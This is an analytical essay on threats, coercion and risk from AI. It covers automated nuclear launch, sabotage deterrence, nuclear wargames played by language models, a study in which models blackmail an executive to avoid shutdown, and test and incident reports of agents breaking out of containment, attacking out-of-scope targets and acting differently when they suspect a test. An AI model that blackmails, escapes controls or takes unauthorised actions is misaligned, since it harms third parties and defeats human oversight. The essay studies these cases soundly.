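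A government might make its nuclear threats more believable by letting a computer decide when to launch. A threat that would also ruin the country making it is hard to believe, because the leader can still decide not to give the order. A computer programmed to launch under set conditions will launch when they are met, however much that harms the country that owns it. To guarantee retaliation, the Soviet Union built a partly automated system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand. If its sensors detected a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil and it had lost contact with the leadership, it passed the authority to launch to an officer in a bunker, who made the final decision.

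### An automated threat over Estonia

Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, tested whether automation would also help an aggressor government. They asked British participants to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030. Everyone first read a vague warning from Vladimir Putin that NATO should not use missiles or strike aircraft there, then an explicit threat to fire at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries if NATO did so. In one version of the threat, Putin kept control of the launch. In the other, an AI system would launch automatically when Russian sensors detected the missiles or aircraft.

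The first study had 800 participants from the general public. Automation raised their average estimate of the chance that Russia would carry out the threat by 12.3 percentage points. With automation, 20 percent strongly opposed crossing Putin's red line, compared with 10.9 percent without it. For a second study of about 1,060 people, the researchers removed a sentence saying that a computer would make the final decision. Automation still made the threat more believable, but its effect on people's willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant.

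In the third study, 117 members of the British parliament put the chance of a Russian launch at about 39 percent in both versions, yet their support for crossing the red line was about 9 points lower when the threat was automated. The rule that a target complies when *c* is less than *pD* can't explain this if *p* stayed the same. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians were less sure of their estimates when a machine was in charge, or expected voters to forgive them more readily for backing down.

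Automation also added over 13 points to the public's estimate of the chance that Russia would launch by mistake even if NATO respected the red line. This chance is *q*, the danger that remains after the target complies, and it rose by about as much as *p*. Backing down would therefore reduce the danger to Britain by no more than before, but people in the first study were more willing to do it. Perhaps they assumed that Russia would switch the system off once it had won, or perhaps they were just more frightened. If governments reacted in the same way, they would make larger concessions to automated threats and also be left in more danger.

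Compared with the vague warning, both explicit threats also made the public see Russia as more threatening and made them more inclined to support military spending. So all four harmful effects of a threat appear in the experiment, although only as opinions about an imaginary war.

Participants read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the Russian order. In reality this would be hard to confirm, as Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) acknowledge in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*. A government wouldn't show its source code to an enemy who might find a weakness in it, and it would be tempted to claim that it had a system it had never built. Like the toy gun, that bluff would be much safer than the real thing. In September 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged that a warning of an American attack was a false alarm and didn't report it to his superiors. A fully automated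 system would have had nobody to make that judgment. Schwartz and Horowitz think most leaders are unlikely to adopt such a system, and they call the effects they found "meaningful but modest".

### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

AI can also be the subject of a threat. In 2025 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, described a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Under MAIM, a state that fears a rival will build superintelligence (AI that vastly exceeds human abilities at nearly all intellectual tasks) threatens to sabotage the rival's project before it succeeds. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes how such sabotage could escalate from cyberattacks and tampering with models to destroying data centres or chip supply chains. If every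 major power expects its rivals to respond with sabotage, each should be deterred from trying to build superintelligence first.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned its lead in AI into a permanent advantage. Their proposal is partly a prediction that governments will make such threats anyway, so on their view the useful question is how to make the threats stable.

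In nuclear deterrence, an attacker stands to lose its cities. Under MAIM, a state that defies the threat stands to lose mainly the project it was told not to pursue, which may not be enough to stop it. Suppose a government would gain 1,000 from building superintelligence and lose 100 if its rivals wrecked the attempt. Ellsberg's formula for the critical risk, *A* / (*A* + *B*), gives

1,000 / (1,000 + 100) ≈ 91 percent

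The government will go ahead unless it thinks sabotage is more likely than that to succeed. If sabotage would also start a war that the government counts as a loss of 10,000, the critical risk falls to about 9 percent. MAIM therefore works only if sabotage is extremely reliable or carries the prospect of something far worse.

Critics doubt that the sabotage would be reliable. *Refining MAIM*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, questions whether it could stop a rival's progress. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* says the basic threat isn't credible because neither side could carry it out without using nuclear weapons. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on threatening ballistic attacks, which it considers dangerously unstable. Threatening war in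 this way would have the same problems of credibility and accident that nuclear threats already have.

The threat also needs a red line that both sides can see. MIRI objects that the red lines for AI development are unclear and that nobody can monitor them. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that the proposal underestimates how hard it is to observe a rival's progress. A state that can't tell how far a rival has got may miss a dangerous project or attack a harmless one. Attacking a harmless project also weakens deterrence, because states can no longer trust that holding back will keep them safe.

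These objections are serious, but they depend on governments valuing superintelligence very highly. If a government feared losing control of its own system and valued success at only 100, its critical risk would be 50 percent, and less reliable sabotage would be enough to deter it.

MAIM could impose losses on countries even if no one attacked. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* notes that the threat alone might lead countries to police themselves and avoid provocative research. They would then lose the benefits of that research, and they would also have to pay to guard their data centres and spy on their rivals. But the concession may benefit bystanders, unlike handing a wallet to a robber, because a country that gives up a dangerous AI project makes everyone else safer, and possibly itself too.

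### Language models in nuclear crises

Governments may also consult AI systems about whether to threaten someone. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then chose a public signal and an action, which didn't have to match, while its opponent did the same. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a chosen action with a more violent one, and only the affected player knew it was an accident.

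At least one side made nuclear signals in every game. Claude used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. Gemini chose all-out nuclear war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times by accident according to the main text, though some footnotes say it chose to.

Opponents de-escalated after only 25 percent of 268 nuclear-level actions, and after 18 percent of those at or above the tactical threshold. The 25 percent measures something different from the three successes in ten that Downes and Glaser found for governments, though the two rates are close. The 268 actions seem to include nuclear strikes as well as threats, and a player could de-escalate by fighting less fiercely without conceding anything. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved some concession, even when it was losing badly, so the success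 rate was zero if success means obtaining a concession. The 25 percent also does not show whether nuclear moves restrained anyone, because we would need to compare it with how often players de-escalated after other kinds of move.

The main reason for caution is that the game had no victims. A model lost nothing real when it lost a simulated city, so *D* was only whatever its training and instructions led it to treat as a loss. Its instructions were to play a national leader in a contest that somebody would win. Fear of an accident helped to settle the Cuban crisis, but the game had no equivalent. Human players in a wargame don't risk their lives either, so they are a fairer comparison than real leaders. In one earlier US–China wargame without nuclear options, models could be more aggressive than national security experts.

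For anyone testing such systems, Payne's more useful finding may be how much a deadline changed GPT-5.2's behavior. The model rarely escalated far in its four open-ended games against the other models, and it lost all four. When the scenario set a time limit, it used tactical nuclear weapons in every game and won six out of eight. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so other differences between them may have contributed. Still, a test without a deadline would have made the model look much more restrained than it was.

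Payne also suggests that credibility can speed up a conflict. When two copies of Claude played each other, each found the other highly credible, and the game reached nuclear use by the fourth turn and ended by the seventh. But two copies of GPT-5.2 also trusted each other's signals, and their game lasted the full 40 turns. One game of each kind isn't enough to show a pattern.

### How often models recommend a threat

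*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used single questions instead of long games. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and the researchers tested eight models on several versions of each, using the names of real countries. They asked every question five times, with the answer options in random order, and collected about 380,000 responses. In the escalation scenarios, a model had to recommend no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force.

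Models recommended a nuclear option in 8 percent (ERNIE) to 23 percent (GLM) of their answers, and most of these recommendations were for threats. Gemini recommended nuclear use most often, but only in 1.9 percent of its answers, and it was also the most likely to recommend not escalating at all.

This seems far milder than Payne's results, but some of the difference arises because the benchmark counts answers and Payne counts whole games. A player with an independent 15 percent chance of making a nuclear threat each turn has a 91 percent chance of making at least one in 15 turns, roughly the average length of Payne's games. The benchmark can't show whether such threats would work, because nobody responds to them.

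The answers were also unstable, with all five runs agreeing on only 43 percent of the escalation questions. An adviser who asked the same question twice might be told to threaten nuclear war the first time and not the second. Seven of the eight models recommended nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Jensen and colleagues point out that different advice for different countries may be strategically appropriate, but their design can't test whether it is.

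These simulated threats won no concessions and frightened no one, but the studies bear on how likely a government would be to carry out its threats if it came to rely on such advice. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe a further danger. In simulations with 12 models, nuclear strikes went ahead against a supervisor's commands. A government relying on such a system could not convincingly assure its target that it would hold back if the target complied.

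### Blackmail by a model

In all these cases, either a government makes the threat or a model plays a government. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, tested whether models would threaten people on their own behalf. They gave a model control of a fictional company's email system. The emails showed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. Nobody told the model to threaten him.

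In one demonstration, Claude wrote to an executive that his wife and the board would hear about his affair if he went ahead with a planned wipe. It added, "Cancel the 5pm wipe, and this information remains confidential." The message has all the elements of a coercive threat, including a deadline and an assurance.

The researchers tested 16 models from several companies. In the main version, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96 percent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 percent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 percent.

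The researchers acknowledged that the scenario was artificial. The emails put the secret and the deadline side by side, and the researchers had deliberately left the model few other ways to avoid being shut down. A model might have continued the story in the way the clues suggested. The researchers also said they knew of no such case in real use, so the 96 percent isn't an estimate of how often an office assistant would blackmail someone.

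Researchers also asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1 percent of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real and in 6.5 percent of those in which it wrote that it was being tested. This is evidence against the model only playing along, though what a model writes about its beliefs may not explain what it does. The result also means that a model may behave better when it recognises a test.

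Later results are much better. Anthropic reported that its models, starting with Claude Haiku 4.5 (October 2025), did not resort to blackmail in this test. Newer models can often tell that they are being tested, however, which complicates these results. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal signs of this awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, its behaviour got worse in some tests.

The fictional executive lost nothing, but a real one could suffer all the harms of a threat, whether or not the model would have carried it out. He might give in, and would be afraid either way. His company might keep AI systems away from its email, which would be a precaution cost. A threat like this also needs none of the methods used to make nuclear threats believable, because the sender loses almost nothing by sending an email. *p* can therefore be high even though *D* is only a scandal.

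Most of the harm from the executive's concession would also fall on other people. Suppose exposure would do him 100 units of harm, and he is 90 percent sure that the model will carry out its threat. Because he had good reason to shut the system down, leaving it running does 1 unit of harm to him and 1,000 to his employer and the public. He gives in to avoid an expected loss of 90. The earlier limit, that a single concession is worth less than the harm threatened, holds for him but not for everyone affected, whose combined loss is about ten times the harm the scandal would have done.

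## Judging AI systems by the risks they impose

The model that blackmailed the fictional executive made a demand and set a deadline. Most of the AI systems that worry people do neither. A system that might one day break into a hospital's network, for example, is a hazard rather than a threat, because nobody is using that possibility to get anything out of the patients, and the company that built the system would much rather it never happened.

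Someone who faces a risk without a demand has nothing to concede, but she also can't reduce the risk by complying. A robbery victim can lower her danger from *p* to *q* by handing over her wallet. For someone living with a hazard, *p* and *q* are the same, because nobody is offering to remove the hazard in return for a concession.

A coercer needs his target to know about the danger and gains by exaggerating it, as Khrushchev did with his missiles. An AI company may boast about how powerful its system is, but it has commercial reasons to play down the danger. Threats therefore tend to frighten people more than the danger warrants, while people can be exposed to a hazard they have never heard of.

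The arguments about conditional intentions don't apply to a company that doesn't intend to hurt anyone under any conditions. Such a company is more like Beth driving home drunk than like the robber, so the natural complaint against it is recklessness or negligence.

AI systems also differ from the robber in that they help many of the people they endanger. A woman whose doctor uses AI to find a tumour early may be much better off overall, even if the same technology exposes her to a small chance of disaster. Any comparison with a world without AI has to subtract such benefits from the harm.

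### The costs that remain

AI can frighten people who have never used it. In December 2026, millions of British benefit claimants were still unable to use many online services on the fifth day after an AI-assisted cyberattack, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. The government hadn't said who was responsible, but a claimant locked out of her account has good reason to worry, whoever did it. A general fear of what AI may do isn't tied to a specific event like this and has no deadline. The surveys of nuclear fear suggest that the effects of such a general fear could be mostly mild, but AI is a different danger and the comparison is only a guess.

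The costs of precaution are easier to find. That same month the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published results from a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, at a typical cost of $168. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by urging organisations to fix vulnerabilities within hours, monitor their systems continuously and take outdated ones offline. Even a firm that has never bought anything from OpenAI has to pay for these measures. However, Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that the centre's Peter Haigh said none of the advice was new. Much of the spending would have been sensible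 anyway, so only the extra spending caused by the new urgency counts as a cost of AI.

AI subjects people to others' decisions in almost the same way that atomic threats do, because that subjection never depended on a demand. A few companies decide which systems to release, and most of the people who may suffer from a bad decision can't refuse. The chance of disaster also remains, but it comes in two forms that need to be treated differently.

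### Frequent failures and single catastrophes

Suppose an AI system fails harmfully in 1 of every 10 million sessions, and people use it for a billion sessions a year. The expected number of failures is

1,000,000,000 / 10,000,000 = 100

If the failures are independent, a year will nearly always have between 70 and 130 of them, and the chance of a year with none is effectively zero. Each session is very safe, but the company, like the landowner who tips poison into a river with a million people downstream, can be sure that it will hurt people.

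Suppose another system has a 1 percent chance of causing a single catastrophe 10,000 times as bad as one of those failures. Its expected harm also equals that of 100 failures. But there is a 99 percent chance that the catastrophe never happens, leaving no victims to compensate and no accident to learn from.

A billion sessions without a failure would practically prove that the failure rate was lower than 1 in 10 million, but a year without the catastrophe proves very little about its probability. Someone who began the year thinking an annual probability of 1 percent and one of 0.01 percent were equally likely should end it only about 50.2 percent confident in the lower figure. For the same reason, 81 years without nuclear war are consistent with a wide range of annual risks, and AI has a much shorter record.

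A company would need about 30 million realistic trials without a failure to be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 10 million. If a catastrophe can happen only once, nobody can run the real event to see what happens, so people have to reason from smaller accidents and near misses.

An average failure rate doesn't show which kind of exposure people face. All those sessions run copies of the same model, so they share its flaws. If there were a 1 percent chance each year that a software update would make 10,000 sessions fail at once, the expected number of failures would still be 100 a year. Most years would have none, and the company might conclude that its system was perfectly safe.

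### From a test result to a risk

In September 2026, AISI reported on a test of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*. Researchers asked the model to complete a cybersecurity exercise and watched whether it would attack targets outside the exercise. In 29.2 percent of runs it carried out a complete supply-chain attack, which means inserting malicious code into software that other people rely on. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3 percent of runs. A language model simulated all the targets, so nobody was harmed.

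It would be a mistake to conclude that Astra attacks someone in 29 of every 100 sessions. An estimate of the harm it does in a year needs at least five numbers:

expected harm = *N* × *s* × *f* × *g* × *h*

*N* is the number of sessions, *s* is the share of them in which the dangerous situation arises, and *f* is how often the model fails in that situation. *g* is the share of failures that get past the safeguards, and *h* is the average harm those failures cause. AISI's test measured *f*.

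Suppose such a situation arises in 1 of every 100,000 sessions, and safeguards stop 99 percent of the attacks. A billion sessions then include 10,000 dangerous situations, which lead to 2,920 attempted attacks, of which about 29 succeed. If *s* and *g* are both ten times lower, the expected number of successful attacks falls to 0.3, and if they are ten times higher, it rises to about 2,900. These values are invented, but real estimates of *s* and *g* could easily be that uncertain. In that case, the expected number of successful attacks would be uncertain by a factor of ten thousand even if *f* were measured perfectly.

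AISI modelled its test on earlier incidents, so the scenarios were more likely than most conversations to provoke an attack. It also switched off the filters OpenAI uses to block this kind of activity, to see what the model would attempt without them. Both choices make sense in a test, but they make the conditions different from ordinary use.

Even *f* isn't a fixed property of the model. In the ten scenarios most likely to set off an attack, researchers stated more plainly that anything not listed was out of bounds, and complete attacks fell from 26 in 50 runs to 4 in 49 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*). Astra also often asked for permission first. An automated reply told it to use its best judgment, and it sometimes treated that as a yes. A person who answered "no" might have stopped some of those attacks.

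According to AISI, the main limitation is that the model may have noticed it was in a simulation. This could bias the result in either direction, since a model might act more recklessly if it believes nothing is real, or more carefully if it believes somebody is watching. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) quotes AISI as saying it is "possible the model could attempt this unsanctioned behaviour" in the real world.

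OpenAI's own simulation ranked the two models in the opposite order. Across more than 54,000 tasks from inside the company, Astra set off fewer serious warnings than Sol, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. The table compares the results for Astra.

| Test of GPT-6 Astra | Result | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, all scenarios | Complete supply-chain attacks | 29.2% |
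| AISI, ten most provocative scenarios | 26 attacks in 50 runs | 52% |
| AISI, same ten with clearer limits | 4 attacks in 49 runs | 8% |
| OpenAI, simulated internal tasks | 34 serious warnings in 54,218 tasks | 0.06% |

The rates for the same model differ by a factor of more than 800. They also count different things, since OpenAI's warnings included offences such as using a service's login details to read private messages. A low rate on routine tasks is reassuring only about those tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable across settings.

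The formula also doesn't show that safeguards can fail together. If two safeguards each stop 99 percent of attacks and fail independently, only 1 attack in 10,000 gets through both, but if the same attacks defeat both, 1 in 100 does. AISI also warns that isolating and monitoring models may become less reliable as the models get better at escaping and harder to oversee, so *g* may rise as *h* does.

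The perfect score in December's break-in test measures what a model *can* do when told to attack, not what it tends to do unasked, so it bears more on misuse by criminals. That test also had easy conditions. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several, including no human defenders and a misconfigured router that gave the models a better start than AISI intended.

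### A risk that became an injury

On 21 July 2026 AISI announced that every model in its cybersecurity tests had tried to cheat at least some of the time. AISI defined cheating as taking an out-of-scope or forbidden action to reach the goal. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports a rate of 12.6 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. By then, this kind of cheating had already hurt an outside company.

Between 8 and 13 July, OpenAI was evaluating its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves. The agents were supposed to stay in a closed environment, but they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, and ran their own code on 41 of the machines that serve its datasets. No person had ordered the attack. According to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*, OpenAI has conceded that warning signs in the preceding weeks could have led it to respond earlier.

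Hugging Face hadn't agreed to be part of the evaluation, and it had to deal with intruders in its systems. We can recognize this as an outcome-harm without a theory of pure risk. The incident also shows that assuming agents fail independently can be badly wrong, because these agents were passing messages to one another.

A similar episode at AISI ended better. In one of its tests, agents had access to the live internet, and in 10 of 122 runs they took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. AISI says a human maintainer caught the code and refused it. The agent's conduct was as bad as if the maintainer had accepted the code, and the software's users were safe only because one person was paying attention.

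Nobody knows how many such episodes there have been. Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI* describes four from June 2026, three of which OpenAI discovered only in August or September. In one, a model used cryptocurrency from a stranger's wallet to pay for something it needed, reasoning that the money was probably abandoned. *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* (Marcus, 2026) cites an Axios report of tens of thousands of incidents at OpenAI and other companies, most of them not known to have caused harm. Some of these may have caused damage that nobody has noticed. We also can't calculate a failure rate without knowing how many sessions the companies ran.

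### How officials define AI risk

The OECD separates these cases by whether harm occurred. Under its 2024 definitions, an AI *incident* is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm, such as injury, property damage, disruption of critical infrastructure or a violation of human rights. An AI *hazard* is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. This is narrower than the sense of "hazard" used so far, which includes a rotten bridge even when nothing happens on it. The attack on Hugging Face was therefore an incident, while the malicious code that the maintainer refused was a hazard.

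The word "plausibly" can be read broadly. The OECD runs a public monitor of news reports about both categories, and warns that the entries aren't its official views. OECD's *OpenAI Deploys GPT-6 Astra Amid Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026) is about a product launch, and its reasoning starts from the model's ability to hack. If a capable product's release can count as a hazard, the number of hazards depends heavily on how many launches journalists cover. Perkovich's dispute over whether Russia had made 1 nuclear threat or 135 was also about definitions.

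On 16 October 2026, three American agencies, including the National Security Agency, published voluntary guidance on "control incidents", a category based on the boundary crossed instead of the harm done. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* describes these as significant actions by highly capable agents that breach the limits on their task or on human oversight, without an operator or attacker directing them. Both the Hugging Face attack and the AISI near miss fit this description. Including both is useful for learning about future danger, since the difference between them was mostly luck and vigilance.

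The European Union's AI Act can apply without an injury or a breach. It defines risk as a combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. This is close to expected harm, although the Act doesn't require regulators to multiply the two. It lists high-risk uses, such as recruitment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. It also has a separate category of systemic risk for general-purpose models, and presumes that a model has the capabilities to qualify if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Lists and computing power are crude measures of probability and severity, but regulators can check them before anyone gets hurt.

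The definition also leaves out who imposes the risk and who bears it. By this definition, two systems with the same probability and severity of harm are equally risky, even if one endangers only people who chose to use it and the other endangers its users' neighbours.

### Deciding for other people

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) imagines sitting in a taxi with two close relatives when a drawbridge begins to rise. The driver asks whether he should try to jump the gap. Any sensible passenger would say no to a jump that would save five minutes but have a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the car.

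Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, compares the driver to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who was then deciding whether to release GPT-5. He admits that a useful AI model is worth much more than five minutes. But he thinks an AI that escaped human control could kill all eight billion people, and that nobody can say how likely this is. He also objects that Altman had asked almost none of those people for permission. OpenAI released GPT-5 that month and no catastrophe followed, but this doesn't refute Häggström, because the taxi would also have landed safely 99 times out of 100.

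It is hard to get permission from everyone a technology puts at risk. In medicine, informed consent gives every patient a veto over her own treatment. If everyone had a veto over any technology that affected everyone, nobody could build one. Häggström cites the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who thinks a weaker arrangement shouldn't be called informed consent, because individuals can't opt out. Häggström therefore asks for collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. But the largest AI companies are mostly American, and even an ideal American election would leave out about 96 percent of the people at risk, who would have no more say than Austria has over other countries' nuclear weapons.

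Douglas, Lacey and Howard (2025), researchers at Australia's national science agency, ask who decides about a risk, who benefits from it and who faces it. A rock climber does all three, so she has little reason to complain. With a self-driving taxi, the company decides and profits, the passenger accepts some risk in return for a ride, and a pedestrian may face the risk without any say or direct benefit. People who depend on someone else's decisions about an AI system are at risk of domination, whether or not the system injures them.

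Douglas and colleagues argue that decision-makers can keep this dependence from turning into domination by meeting their ethical responsibilities to the people affected. But good behaviour alone doesn't end domination, just as a slave with a kind master is still a slave. Even if the company tries to be careful, the pedestrian also needs someone who can make it stop, such as a regulator or a court.

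### How safe is safe enough?

AI companies currently answer this question largely by themselves. OpenAI's safety rules include a "Critical" level of cyber capability. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra reached this level, meaning that with the right tools the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released the model after strengthening its protections. Those precautions may well have been adequate, but OpenAI itself set the threshold, judged the evidence and decided to release the model.

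*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) argues that this reverses a sound tradition. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project, helped found modern risk analysis. He held that in a democracy, experts should only measure a risk, and society should decide how much of it to accept. For nuclear power, he recommended a limit of about 1 death a year per 10,000 people, roughly the risk people accept in daily life.

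Starr also distinguished between valuing harm by its total and valuing it by the burden on each individual. Disabling one person for a year does the same total harm as disabling 365 people for a day each, but it is worse if the individual burden matters. He thought democracies used both scales, whereas autocratic governments and military organisations tended to use the total. A hundred small failures and one very large one can therefore deserve different treatment even when their expected harm is equal.

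Starr's limit is stricter than the AI risk some people would accept. Häggström discusses the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who would accept up to a 2 percent chance that continued AI development causes human extinction. Aaronson reasons that AI might also save humanity from other dangers. Spread over twenty years, 2 percent is about 1 chance in 1,000 of dying each year, ten times Starr's upper limit.

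Häggström adds that nobody should apply such a figure to each new model separately. If every release carried an independent 2 percent risk of extinction, humanity would probably be extinct after 35 releases. But the risks are probably not independent. If the danger depends mainly on whether a shared training method works, surviving the early releases is some evidence that it does, and the total risk grows more slowly.

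Khlaaf and Myers West distrust talk of extinction altogether. They call the existential risks "speculative" and argue that AI companies and some safety organisations combine them with fear of an arms race with China to justify weaker safety standards, especially for military systems. Häggström takes the risk of extinction seriously and concludes that the standards should be much stricter. So belief in existential risk doesn't by itself lead to stricter or weaker standards. It leads to weaker ones when people also believe that a rival will build the technology anyway and do it less safely. All three, however, want democratic institutions to set the limits.

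The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy, because there are no similar past events or established theory to base them on. This is a good reason to distrust a figure like 2 percent, but it doesn't justify a government in ignoring the risk, which in effect sets the figure at zero.

Multiplying probability by deaths can also mislead when the probability is tiny. Häggström calculates that a one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, which he thinks deserves serious weight. But he doesn't treat the calculation as decisive, because the same method can make almost any remote possibility outweigh everything else. For example, crossing the street has some minuscule chance of starting a chain of events that ends in a world war, but people still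 do it. He instead wants developers to show that the risk is small before they release a model. Since no test can rule out a rare catastrophe, developers may be unable to show this for the most powerful systems, in which case his proposal would amount to a ban on them.

A ban or a delay could cost lives too. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote in 2023 that slowing AI down would cause deaths that the technology could have prevented, and called such deaths a form of murder. Suppose that advanced AI would save a million lives a year through better medicine. A year's delay then costs a million lives. It saves more than that on average if it lowers the chance of killing all eight billion people by more than

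1,000,000 / 8,000,000,000 = 1 in 8,000

Whether a delay is justified therefore depends on how much it would reduce the risk, as well as on how large the risk is. Even if the chance of extinction is 10 percent, a delay gains nothing if nobody would use the time to make AI safer or if another country would go ahead anyway. But a year's delay would do twice as much good as harm if the chance were only 0.1 percent and safety work during that year cut it by a quarter.

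### Charging for a catastrophe that hasn't happened

The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed a way to make developers take account of such risks without bans. His 2024 paper *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* starts from the judgment-proof problem, which is that some defendants can't pay the damages they owe. The problem is most severe here because a big enough disaster might leave no courts to award damages. Weil calls such risks uninsurable. He proposes that courts add punitive damages when a system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been part of something much worse, so that developers pay for the uninsurable risk in advance.

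Suppose a model has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing 10 trillion dollars of damage. The expected damage is 100 million dollars. A company that can lose at most 50 billion dollars has an expected loss of only 500,000 dollars, so it has little financial reason to spend more than that on prevention. But if the same flaw will probably cause 20 minor accidents first, and courts add 5 million dollars to the damages for each one, the company expects to pay the full 100 million.

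Weil also wants the law to require developers to carry liability insurance and to treat the most dangerous AI development like blasting with explosives, where victims don't have to prove negligence. The attack on Hugging Face looks like the sort of case he has in mind. The damage was limited, but agents caused it by defeating the controls meant to contain them, and more capable agents could do far worse in the same way.

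Judges and juries would find the proposal hard to apply, because they would have to put a probability on an event that has never happened. Forecasters' estimates of nuclear risk show how widely such figures can vary. American courts also normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court said in 2003 that awards more than nine times the ordinary compensation will rarely be constitutional. If each of the 20 accidents did 100,000 dollars of damage, an extra 5 million dollars per accident would be 50 times the compensation, so Weil's plan would probably need new legislation.

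It also works only if there are warnings, because the developer of a system that behaves well until it causes a catastrophe would never face the charge. Under this scheme, a developer also pays for all the harm but doesn't collect all the benefit, since patients and other users keep most of what a useful model is worth to them. Large awards might therefore discourage some products that do more good than harm.

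Charging companies for near misses gives them a reason not to look for them. Even without such a charge, OpenAI took months to identify some of its June incidents. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude had, among other things, sent a false tip about a murder through a police website. The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве* reports that Washington then told AI companies to notify the victims of such incidents. If each notification could lead to a claim for a share of the cost of a hypothetical catastrophe, companies would be less eager to search their records unless someone else also had the right to search them.
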